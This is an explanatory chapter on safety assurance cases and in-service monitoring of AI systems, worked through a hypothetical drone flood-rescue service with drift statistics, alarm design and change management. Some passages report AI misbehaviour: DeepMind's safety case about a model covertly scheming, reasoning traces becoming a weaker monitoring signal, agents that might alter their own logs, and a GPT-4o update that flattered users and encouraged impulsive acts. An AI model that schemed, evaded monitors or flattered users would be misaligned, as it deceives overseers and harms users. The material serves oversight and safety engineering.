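Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, thinks that arguing for a system's safety encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to prove that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is. "There is always a way to argue that something is safe," she wrote in *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from about 2011. She concludes that regulators should not base certification on an argument for safety. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that keeping this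 bias out of a safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible.

Haddon-Cave listed seven causes of the accident that built up over three decades, including poor design, a history of fuel leaks, an ageing aircraft and budget cuts. The safety case was one of them, and the best missed opportunity to catch the danger. Leveson's slides also state that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases, which overstates the finding.

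Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" but recommended renaming them "risk cases", writing them in-house, keeping them short and giving operators and maintainers a major role. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) reports that the government's response included a new military aviation authority. The Military Aviation Authority still uses safety cases, and its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the Nimrod's lessons and other common pitfalls.

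### Replies to the criticism

One reply is that confirmation bias affects other kinds of approval too. In the System Safety Mailing List thread *NYTimes* (2014), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. It's a fair question, but he offered no data, and those engineers could suffer from it as well.

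A more practical reply is to change what a case must contain. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defined a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) also requires a documented search for defeaters, which are reasons why the system might not be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby want defeaters to be as essential to a case as the hazard log is to safety engineering. They also propose counter-cases, which make the best argument that the top-level claim is false. For the flood service, a counter-case might argue that the drones will lead to deaths because coordinators will stop sending boats to streets without flags.

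Hawkins proposes that the team look for challenges to each level of the argument and respond to them before developing the next. His example is an insulin pump whose main claim rests on controlling three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. If someone objects at this stage that a hazard is missing, the designers can still change the pump. Once the design is finished, the same objection could delay delivery, so everyone has a reason to dismiss it.

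A team can still record only the objections it can answer, so independent review matters. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that these reviewers usually come in late and only occasionally. A reviewer of the flood case could start by checking who raised each defeater and whether any of them changed the design. If the team raised every defeater itself and closed them all within a week, the search probably wasn't serious.

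### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

There is little evidence on whether safety cases work. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) found almost no serious research on whether the money and effort spent on them would do more good in other safety work. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. All three researchers work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious motive to understate the evidence.

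A fair trial of safety cases would be hard to run because few companies would pay to assure the same system twice, and serious accidents are usually too rare to compare. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety methods also lack such evidence. They suggest asking whether, and in what circumstances, a safety case works better than alternatives such as detailed rules for each industry.

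Until somebody answers that question, the flood service has modest reasons to write a case. Writing one forces the team to state what its tests are supposed to prove, and gives specific claims to dispute to whoever signs off. The service shouldn't lower a risk rating just because a case exists.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and tests suggested that this model lacked them.

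*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people led by Stephen Barrett examined the case using Assurance 2.0. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other. They then built their own model of the system, worked out ways it could cause harm, checked every step of the argument and wrote three counter-cases. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

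The team compared the published case with what engineers expect in fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear power:

| Expected | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| System definition | No clear boundary. The "model" might or might not include tools and memory, and "internal deployment" might mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Hazard log | Three threat descriptions in prose, with no structured record of causes, consequences and severity |
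| Criticality rating | None, so readers could not tell how much rigour the case needed |
| Residual risk | A list of defeaters, with no estimate of the risks or reasons for accepting them |
| Upkeep | An informal statement that the case also covered immediate successors within four months, with no measurable condition for ending it |

The missing expiry condition matters because the case depended on models lacking certain abilities, and developers want models to gain some of them. For example, a model that understands its situation better is also a more useful assistant.

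The reviewers also looked for examples of severe harm that needed no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had set a threshold of $1 billion. The Knight Capital loss falls below it, which makes the CrowdStrike example the stronger one. Both events were accidents, so they count more against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model could not cause severe harm, than against the narrower claim about scheming in its text.

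The reviewers weighed each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They gave no figures because the probabilities were too subjective.

The review shows that outsiders can find important gaps in about four person-months. It is weaker evidence that they needed Assurance 2.0 to do so, since many of the concerns had already come up when the team first read the case. The review also does not show that DeepMind's engineering was poor. The company may have had unpublished records, and the reviewers could not tell whether it had used the case to make a deployment decision or published it as research.

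### Who may accept the risk

After the review, somebody has to accept whatever risk remains. For the risk levels in MIL-STD-882E, Pentagon acquisition policy determines who signs:

| Residual risk | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree first? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official of a military service or agency | Yes |
| Serious | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes | Yes |
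| Medium or low | Programme manager | No |

This arrangement prevents a programme manager who is behind schedule from accepting a serious risk alone. However, anyone who lowers a rating also lowers the rank of the person who must sign. A reviewer should look closely at any risk rated just below a boundary, especially if the team has changed its unit of measurement.

Suppose the flood service adopts the same scheme. Even if a second viewer makes independent errors, 1.6 people per flood go unseen on average. If one in 25 of them dies, that is 0.064 deaths per flood, which still counts as a high risk. The programme manager can't accept it, so the case goes to the head of the regional emergency authority.

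That official can't decide whether to sign from the rating alone. Suppose that without drones, the boat crews would overlook 40 of the same 200 people, and 1.6 of them would die. Refusing the system because its risk is high would then lead to more deaths. The comparison holds only if the boats keep searching as they do now. If the service sells two boats because the drones have made searching easier, someone has to redo the calculation.

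In Britain, a senior responsible owner or the user endorses the safety case for military equipment, and others assure it independently. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) also expects the people who receive the equipment to formally accept ownership. This gives them a chance to object if the training or instructions never arrived.

Signatories also need to understand what they are signing, which is harder when they have little time and AI has drafted part of the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision makers set out their understanding in a separate, short assurance case. They would show that they can explain the system and the argument for its safety, reason about them, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge the case and revise their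 view. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. For example, a colleague could ask the head of the emergency authority what the coordinator would see if the detection software stopped. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not tried them on real decision makers.

### Conditions, limited release and refusal

An approval should cover a particular version of the system in particular conditions. For the flood service, it might include these terms:

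- It covers model version 4 at the tested alert threshold, within the existing operating limits.
- A second viewer is on duty whenever the drones fly.
- Boats still search streets without flags once the people already flagged are safe.
- It ends after three floods or on 30 September, whichever comes first.

The system should stop flying on the expiry date unless someone renews the approval. If it may continue until someone objects, a busy official can extend the approval indefinitely by doing nothing. The right approval period depends on how quickly the evidence goes out of date. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends reviewing equipment safety cases at least every two years, but that interval would be too long for a model that its supplier updates every month. The ministry also suggests limiting the use of equipment when maintenance, training or crew numbers fall short, until someone fixes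 the problem.

A limited release suits a case that supports only part of its claim. If the component's performance in deep water is still in doubt, the service could use the drones only where the water is shallow. Or it could have the boats search every street in the usual order and use flags only to send a spare boat. A missed flag would then leave people no worse off than they are today, as long as the crews don't start skipping streets. Either way, the team should rewrite the top-level claim to include the limit. If the original claim stays on the first page and the limit is in an appendix, people will remember the claim and forget the limit.

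A useful refusal identifies the sub-claim that failed and the evidence that could change the decision. The head of the emergency authority might write that the case doesn't support the second sub-claim because no trial lasted longer than two hours. He or she would ask for two 12-hour trials by 1 June and tell the service to keep searching by boat until then. The team should keep the refusal letter in the case so that a later signatory can see what has changed.

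## Monitoring the system in service

The last sub-claim in the flood service's assurance case is that the other four will stay true once the drones are in use. Nobody can test this in advance, so the plan has to specify what people will measure, how bad a result has to be before they act, and who is responsible for noticing it.

### Indicators tied to claims

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, ties each measurement to a claim. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning for this in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. A safety performance indicator combines a metric, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the team has to treat the claim as violated and find out why.

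Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as accidents. Leading indicators should give earlier warning, for example by counting how often a fail-safe unexpectedly takes over. UL 4600 doesn't allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

The flood service's indicators might look like this:

| Signal | Assumption in the case | Possible threshold | How it can mislead |
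|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Boats reach at least 80 of every 100 visible people within an hour | Fewer than 80 in any flood | The count leaves out people nobody ever found |
| Checked samples | The AI component misses at most 5% of visible people | 16 misses among 300 people | The sample may be easier than a real flood |
| Input drift | Footage in service resembles the test footage | A drift score of 0.2 for brightness | Inputs can change harmlessly |
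| Use outside the operating limits | Crews fly only in tested conditions | Any flight after sunset or above 80 metres | The logged altitude may not be the height above the ground |
| Operator behaviour | The control room notices most of the people the component misses | Coordinators spot fewer than half of the people in planted clips | Coordinators may recognise the clips |
| Near misses | The team has found the important hazards | Any report that fits no entry in the hazard log | A rise may only mean that crews report more |

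Outcomes are the most important thing to monitor, but problems take a long time to show up in them. With a coordinator who watches all the footage, the service expects 0.16 deaths per flood among people nobody spots, or about one in a year with six floods. If that rate doubled, the service would still see at most one such death in about 43% of years.

The altitude log can be wrong even when the equipment works. Many drones measure height from the take-off point. If a drone takes off from a hill and logs a height of 80 metres over a valley 30 metres lower, it is 110 metres above the people it is looking for, well outside the tested range. Similarly, a pilot who checks visibility before take-off won't have a record of the fog that arrives 20 minutes later.

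Operator behaviour is hard to interpret without a test. If coordinators accepted 80% of flags last month and 95% this month, the flags may have improved or the coordinators may have stopped checking them. Testing coordinators on recorded clips with known answers distinguishes between the two explanations.

A claim can also fail while its indicator looks normal, so Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a person dies and no leading indicator had crossed its threshold beforehand, the team should log a monitoring failure as well as the death. They present this as early work without trial data, but the check takes almost no effort.

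### Measuring drift in the inputs

Input drift is cheap to monitor because nobody has to label any footage. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how two sets of data are spread across the same bins. Suppose the service sorts frames by brightness:

| | Dark | Medium | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test footage, *r* | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Share of this month's footage, *c* | 40% | 40% | 20% |

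For each bin, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the logarithm of the ratio, then adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (*c* − *r*) ln(*c* / *r*) = 0.2 ln 2 − 0.1 ln 0.8 − 0.1 ln 0.667 ≈ 0.20.

Conventions differ on whether 0.20 is a large value. Some teams raise an alarm at 0.2. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting unusual ship movements, uses a threshold of 0.25, or 0.1 if a second test also finds a difference.

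That second test is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which needs no bins. For every brightness value, the analyst calculates the share of each sample at or below it. The test statistic *D* is the largest gap between the two shares. Here it is at least 0.2, because 40% of this month's frames are dark, compared with 20% of the test frames.

To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the analyst combines the two sample sizes, *n* and *m*, into an effective size, *nm* / (*n* + *m*). With 1,000 test frames and 100 new ones, this is about 91. The formula in *Harbormaster* then gives

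λ = (√91 + 0.12 + 0.11 / √91) × 0.2 ≈ 1.93, and *p* ≈ 2e^(−2λ²) ≈ 0.001.

If the brightness had not changed, a gap this large would appear about once in 1,000 comparisons. But with 10,000 frames in each sample, even a two-percentage-point gap gives a *p* of about 0.04. Large samples make trivial changes statistically significant, and taking many frames from one flight makes this problem worse.

Analysts can also train a simple classifier to tell old data from new. If it succeeds much more often than chance, the data have changed, possibly in a combination of features that comparing one feature at a time would miss.

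Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often drift detectors raise false alarms. He drew daily batches from an unchanging set of census records for 30 days and repeated the experiment five times.

| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

Small batches cause this because random variation alone moves records between bins. With ten bins and a large reference set, PSI averages about 9 / 50 = 0.18 for a batch of 50. That is close to Singh's threshold of 0.2, and he was checking many features at once.

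The KS test gave a false alarm on at most 0.4 days in 30, and detected the largest change that Singh introduced on up to 90% of days. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, gave equally few false alarms but almost never detected a change. A detector that never raises an alarm may be insensitive, so the service should test it on deliberately darkened footage before relying on it.

### Whether drift predicts a loss of accuracy

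Singh did not measure accuracy, and recent experiments suggest that input drift predicts it poorly. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) trained a fraud detection model on data from one period and tested it on data from four later ones. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted in each later period, yet the model's performance showed no statistically significant drop. Retraining at every shift would have brought no measurable benefit.

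Missing a real change is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), researchers used a model that predicts whether people seek treatment and gradually weakened the link between treatment and one of the model's inputs. The model's precision fell substantially over 20 steps, but the KS test found no significant difference at any step, and a second measure of distance between distributions stayed far below its alarm level. Both tests compared one variable at a time, so they missed a change in the relationship between variables.

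The flood service could have the same problem. If people start wearing grey emergency ponchos, the component may miss far more of them, even though the brightness of the footage hardly changes.

Detectors that track errors instead of inputs avoid some of this, though they need the correct answers and may react late. They can also suggest the wrong remedy. *What Changed?* (2026) compared several on artificial data with known changes. When only the inputs had changed, all the error-based detectors that the researchers could tune to avoid false alarms still signalled a need to retrain. One of them, ADWIN, missed 60% of the real changes in another dataset. The researchers' own method made no mistakes, but they also designed the comparison.

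Even correct drift alarms may not lead to a better model. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that learn from a continuous stream of data. The number of correct alarms was significantly correlated with the model's error in 14 of 29 configurations, and in 12 of those, more correct alarms went with higher error. This result depended on how the researchers decided which alarms were correct.

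Measured performance can also mislead. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) studied the monthly score of a model that ranks loans by risk. When the researchers held the strength of the model's predictions fixed and varied only the mix of loans, they reproduced 78% of the variance in that score (95% interval 57% to 100%). The mix of loans could therefore explain most of the variation without any change in the model.

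Similarly, the flood service's miss rate will rise in a month when more people are partly under water. The alarm still matters because those people need rescuing, but separate miss rates for each condition would show whether the model had got worse or the footage was harder that month. The service should treat input drift mainly as a reason to label some footage sooner.

### An alarm for 300 people a month

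Suppose reviewers check each month whether the component detected 300 people visible in footage. It normally misses 3%, or nine people. An alarm sounds at 16 misses, the smallest number above the 5%, or 15 people, that the assurance case allows.

If each person is an independent case, the chance of exactly *k* misses is

C(300, *k*) × 0.03^*k* × 0.97^(300 − *k*),

where C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 300. Adding this up for every *k* from 0 to 15 gives 0.980. The chance of 16 or more is therefore 0.020, so a false alarm sounds in about 2% of months, or once every four years on average.

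If the true miss rate rises to 6%, the same sum with 0.06 and 0.94 gives a probability of 0.279 that the alarm stays silent in a given month. The alarm then sounds with a probability of 0.72, or about seven months in ten. The chance that it stays silent for two months in a row is 0.279² ≈ 8%.

The service could check more people or keep a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Each month, the analyst adds the number of misses to a running score, subtracts 12 and resets the score to zero if it is negative. Twelve is halfway between the nine misses expected at 3% and the 15 expected at 5%. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 5. If the score is zero and the component misses 14 people one month and 15 the next, the score rises to 2 and then to 5. This sets off the alarm, although neither month would have triggered the original one.

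| Design | Average months between false alarms | Average months to notice a rise to 5% | Average months to notice a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people, alarm at 16 | 49 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 600 people, alarm at 28 | 63 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 300 people, cumulative chart | 69 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Doubling the sample gives faster warning but doubles the reviewers' work. The cumulative chart is about as fast as the original alarm and raises fewer false alarms, without adding to that work. It is also useful for small, frequent batches because it combines evidence from successive batches. If reviewers checked 75 people a week and judged each week alone, with an alarm at seven misses, they would notice a rise to 6% in only about one week in six. Researchers have already used cumulative charts to monitor medical AI, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

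These figures are too optimistic if many of the people come from the same flight. With ten people per flight and the correlation of 0.3 used in planning the tests, the number of misses varies almost twice as much from month to month, which causes a false alarm in roughly one month in eight. The service can take fewer people from each flight or raise the threshold, but a higher threshold makes real changes harder to notice.

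Every extra indicator adds false alarms. With ten independent indicators, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm a month, at least one sounds in about 18% of months. Checking the same indicator more often has a similar effect. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a method that limits false alarms however often someone looks. The method checks whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens. It also raises an alarm when the model improves, so someone has to check whether the model got better or worse.

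### When the truth arrives late or never

The calculation assumes that reviewers label the footage straight away. If labelling takes six weeks, the service needs nearly three months on average to notice a rise to 6%. Meanwhile, if each flood has 200 visible people, the component would miss six more people per flood than before. Reviewers should therefore label the newest flood first and complete a small random batch within days.

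Some signals are available immediately. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic because of a change in patients. The model was temporarily taken out of use. A sudden change in the number of flags would also be a good reason to look at footage that day, though it can't show whether the extra flags are correct.

Another option is to track the model's confidence or compare the model with a second one. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, lists both for use without labels. Confidence is a weak signal for the flood service, because a person the component fails to register has no confidence score.

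The choice of what to label matters as much as the speed. Coordinators already judge every flag, but reviewers also have to watch footage without flags, because labels based only on the coordinators' decisions would leave out anyone the component missed.

Boat crews still search unflagged streets, so they can find people under trees or indoors whom the footage can't show. If crews start with 59 unflagged streets chosen at random and find nobody, the service can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all unflagged streets have someone in them. Crews should also record who or what spotted each person first. Otherwise, if a second viewer keeps catching the component's mistakes, the rescue figures won't reflect those mistakes until that viewer is absent.

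In months without a flood, reviewers may have only footage from training flights, with dry streets and cooperative volunteers. A low miss rate on this footage is weak evidence of how well the component works in a flood. The service should plot miss rates for training and flood footage separately and accept that, after a dry summer, it doesn't know how well the component works in water.

### Hurricane forecasts

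Monitoring a system is much easier when the correct answers become known without extra work. For example, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm's position and strength up to five days ahead and issues a new forecast every six hours. Within days, anyone can compare the forecast positions with where the storm went.

The National Weather Service says the center began using AI weather models in its operations in 2025, after testing them with partners. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains how the center scores them. After the season, forecasters reconstruct each storm's path from all the available data. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and that path. The center compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, so having no forecast for a difficult storm can't improve a model's score.

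These were the average track errors in 2025, in nautical miles, for the center's official forecasts and Google DeepMind's model:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

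The comparison excludes the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model wasn't available yet. The five-day figures come from only 59 and 49 forecasts, many for the same storms.

The center also corrects for how hard the storms were to predict. It runs a simple baseline model that knows only a storm's current motion and how past storms behaved, then calculates

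skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

For Atlantic tracks at 48 hours, the baseline error was 191.0 nautical miles, so the official forecasts had a skill of 74% and DeepMind's model 78%.

This correction changes how the center's forecasts of storm strength should be judged. Their average error in the Atlantic at 48 hours was 13.7 knots in 2025, 37% more than in the previous five years, which would have set off an alarm based on raw error. But the storms had become harder to predict. The baseline's error had risen by 40%, so the forecasters' skill was slightly higher than before (41% against 39%). The flood service could make a similar comparison by running an old, unchanged model on each month's footage. If both that model and the current one miss more people than usual, the footage is probably harder.

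DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports, from figures compiled by a former branch chief at the center, that by 6 September DeepMind's track forecasts were beating the official ones by as much as 30% at five days across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. Preliminary figures in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) show the model still ahead on tracks in October. Three days before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida that month, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. Conventional American and European models put landfall too far west and at least a day late.

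One good score doesn't cover everything a model produces. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model was excellent at predicting storm tracks but worse than a simple baseline at predicting strength. Track error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell in September, but its early forecasts shifted far more than the official ones. Officials who have to order an evacuation need a steady forecast, so the center that issues the official forecasts knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, which it measures separately.

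### AI agents

People have to monitor an AI agent's actions as well as its conclusions. Suppose the flood service lets an agent read the boat crews' radio messages, update the list of people awaiting rescue and order fuel. For each action, a log should record the time, the model version, the information the agent had, the tool it used, the result and any human approval. Separate software between the agent and its tools should write the log, so that the agent can't change it.

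Such a log lets an investigator reconstruct who removed a family from the list and which message came just before. It doesn't show what the agent failed to do, so someone has to compare the list with the radio recordings to find a family that the agent never added. The log also misses anything the agent does through a tool that nobody connected to the log.

Many agents write out their reasoning, which reviewers can read for signs of trouble. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal. A reviewer should therefore treat the reasoning as a source of leads and check the agent's actions and their results.

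People can review only a fraction of those actions. If the agent takes 2,000 a month and ten are harmful, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one harmful action. The reviewer does better by checking every action of the most dangerous kind, such as removing a name from the list, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because the team may be wrong about which kinds are dangerous.

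Reviewing a removal afterwards is also too late for a boat that has already turned back, so the service should require a person to approve removals before they take effect. People can start approving out of habit, so the log should show how long each approval took, and the service should occasionally plant a wrong removal in an exercise to see whether anyone stops it.

There is little evidence on how well mechanisms such as monitoring and audit logs work over time. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of such mechanisms. Many proposed a design or a prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic use or over a long period.

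### Who reads the alarms

Nirujan and colleagues also found that existing mechanisms rarely connect signals from a running system to the people accountable for it. A study based on interviews about health care, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, names the problem in its title. The plan should give every alarm a reader, a deputy and a deadline:

| Alarm | Reader | Deadline |
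|---|---|---|
| Detection has stopped | Coordinator | At once |
| A drone is outside its operating limits | Pilot | One minute |
| A boat crew finds someone in view of a drone but without a flag | Duty officer | End of the shift |
| 16 misses in the monthly sample, or a score of five on the chart | Analyst, then the plan's owner | One working day to check the data, two more to decide whether the drones may keep flying |
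| The monthly figure hasn't arrived | Plan's owner | Fifth day of the next month |

The deadlines depend on how many people could be harmed in the meantime. Three working days is reasonable in a dry month, but if heavy rain is forecast for the next day, the owner has to decide the same day. The plan should also name someone who can ground the drones at night or on a weekend without asking the owner.

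*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for issuing a warning and for stopping the system. The flood service might investigate at 16 misses and suspend flights at 22. If the true miss rate were still 3% and the cases were independent, chance alone would produce 22 misses about once in 7,600 months, so the service would have little reason to delay the suspension for a second opinion.

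The last row of the table covers the case where nobody checks the footage. No alarm sounds, and the dashboard looks the same as in a good month, so a missing figure should count as an alarm. An unannounced test alarm each month would show whether messages still reach someone who answers.

Reviewers can detect ignored alarms if the system records when each alarm sounded, who opened it, what they decided and when. The clearest sign is an alarm that nobody opened. Less obvious signs include 30 alarms closed within a minute, the same reason given for every alarm, or a threshold raised from 16 to 20 without a new calculation the day after a month with 18 misses. Reviewers should also compare the alarm log with the flight log. If an alarm sounded on 3 March and its entry says "under investigation", but the drones flew on 4, 9 and 15 March, the record should name who decided that flying was safe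 and give their reason. If it doesn't, it's possible that nobody made that decision.

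## Handling changes, incidents and reassessment

Alarms detect changes that nobody announced, but most changes are deliberate, such as when a supplier releases a new version, the service buys a camera, or a manager rewrites the rota. The plan should set out beforehand which evidence each kind of change invalidates and how much work it takes to restore that evidence.

### Six kinds of change

For the flood service, the entries might look like this:

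| Change | Reassessment trigger | Evidence it makes invalid | Least work that restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Any new model file | Miss rate, false alarms, and tests that closed hazards in the log | Repeat the independent test with some new footage, then the tests for closed hazards |
| Supplier's model update | Notice from the supplier, or a changed result on a fixed set of images | The same, plus the time flags take to appear | Keep the old version until the new one passes those tests on the control-room computers |
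| New sensor | A different camera, lens or mounting | Altitude limits and every result based on the old images | Recalculate the limits, test on new footage and fly a live trial |
| New threat | A credible report of deception or attack, here or elsewhere | Ratings that assumed nobody would try it | Reopen the hazard, stage the attack in a test and add a safeguard if it works |
| New use | A request or a flight log outside the described mission | The top-level claim, the severity ratings and the operating limits | Repeat the hazard analysis and test whatever the new claim requires |
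| Staff or procedure | Fewer viewers, longer shifts or a rewritten rule | Trials with coordinators, and the software control category | Repeat those trials; the model's own test results still stand |

Kapusta and colleagues require reassessment after "major system changes" and leave each organisation to define the events that trigger it. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether a change is major. Raising the alert threshold changes one number but can more than double the miss rate, while completely redesigning the control-room screen doesn't change the model's miss rate.

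Small changes can also add up. Suppose the service accepts any update that is no more than half a percentage point worse than the version before it. A component that starts with a 3% miss rate could reach 5.5% after five updates that each passed. Testers should therefore compare each version with the original requirement as well as with its predecessor.

They should also look at which people the new version misses. Suppose the old model missed 19 of 630 people and the new one misses 17, but only eight people are missed by both. The new model then finds 11 people the old one missed and misses nine the old one found. If seven of those nine are children, the service has a new hazard that the lower total doesn't show.

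### Adding night flights

Many people are still stranded when the drones land at sunset, so the head of operations wants to fly at night with thermal cameras. This would involve a new sensor, a new use, a retrained model, a night shift and a rewritten rule about sunset. The team should assess all of these together, because the cameras affect how many drones the service needs and the night shift affects how well people check the flags.

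The altitude limits fail first. At 80 metres, the daylight camera's image is 3,840 pixels wide and covers a strip of ground 120 metres wide, which gives 32 pixels per metre. If the thermal camera's image is only 640 pixels wide and its lens covers the same strip, it gives about five pixels per metre, and a person's head spans about one pixel. A narrower lens could restore the 32 pixels per metre, but the strip would then be only 640 / 32 = 20 metres wide. The drones would need six times as many passes to search the same streets, which casts doubt on the claim that boats arrive within an hour.

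The team can work through the rest of the assurance case claim by claim:

| Sub-claim | What still holds | New work |
|---|---|---|
| The AI component misses at most 5% of visible people | Nothing measured in daylight | An independent test on night footage, with enough people in water to judge them separately |
| The control room notices most of the people the component misses | The alarm for stopped detection, once testers confirm it works with the new video | Trials with coordinators watching thermal video in the early hours |
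| Boats reach at least 80 of every 100 visible people within an hour | Evidence about the boats' engines and radios | A full exercise in the dark |
| The team has found the important hazards | Log entries about unchanged equipment | A new search that includes pilots and boat crews who work at night |
| The other claims will stay true in service | The owner and the budget for daytime checks | Night-time readers for the alarms, money for more labelling and a new baseline for measuring drift |

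Using thermal cameras at night also introduces new hazards. Ordinary window glass blocks the infrared light these cameras detect, so a person waving behind a closed window doesn't appear in the image. A wet blanket can hide body heat, and dogs and recently parked cars can look like people. Pilots can no longer check visibility by looking for an unlit landmark a kilometre away.

A night test also needs some people whose positions the testers know in advance, because the definition of "visible" excludes anyone the two reviewers can't see in the thermal footage, such as someone under a wet blanket. In an exercise with 40 volunteers at recorded positions, the reviewers might see 31 and the component might flag 30 of them. The component would have missed only 3% of the visible people, but the drones would have missed a quarter of the volunteers.

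The daytime approval can continue during this work if the team treats the night system as a separate configuration. For the first few nights, boats could follow their usual searchlight routes while one spare boat responds to flags. This arrangement limits the harm from a missed flag and produces footage from real floods. It also introduces a hazard at dusk, when somebody could load the daytime model for a drone with a thermal camera.

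### Configuration records and rollback

A configuration record identifies what the service approved. For the night system, it would list the model file, the alert threshold, the camera and lens, the software that prepares the images, the control-room computers and the number of people on duty. It would also link to the test report for that combination. A record for a language model also needs to include the model's standing instructions and reasoning settings, because changing either can change the model's answers.

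File names don't reliably identify a model, because different files can have the same name. The record should include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one byte will almost certainly change the hash. Before each flight, software can check the file's hash against the record and not start if they differ. Kapusta and colleagues likewise require a way to verify configurations, as well as specified information for every modification request and a process for reviewing each request.

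Before deploying an update, the service can run the new model on live footage without showing its flags to coordinators. Reviewers then compare those flags with the approved model's. This tests the new model under real conditions without affecting where boats are sent, but it doesn't test how coordinators will react to the new flags.

Rollback means returning to an earlier approved configuration. It works only if the service has kept everything that configuration needs, including settings, software libraries and a computer that can run them. Someone on each shift needs the authority to order a rollback, and the crew should hold timed rehearsals. A supplier that hosts the model can make rollback impossible by deleting the old version, so the contract should guarantee access to that version for a time.

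The older version isn't always safer. It may have a security flaw that the update fixed, or its test results may predate a change in the surroundings. If the incident involved people in grey ponchos, testers should check that the old model detects them before anyone relies on it again.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled back an update that had passed its release checks. The company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and could validate their doubts, fuel anger or encourage impulsive actions.

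OpenAI described the causes in a post on 2 May. Developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The model did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

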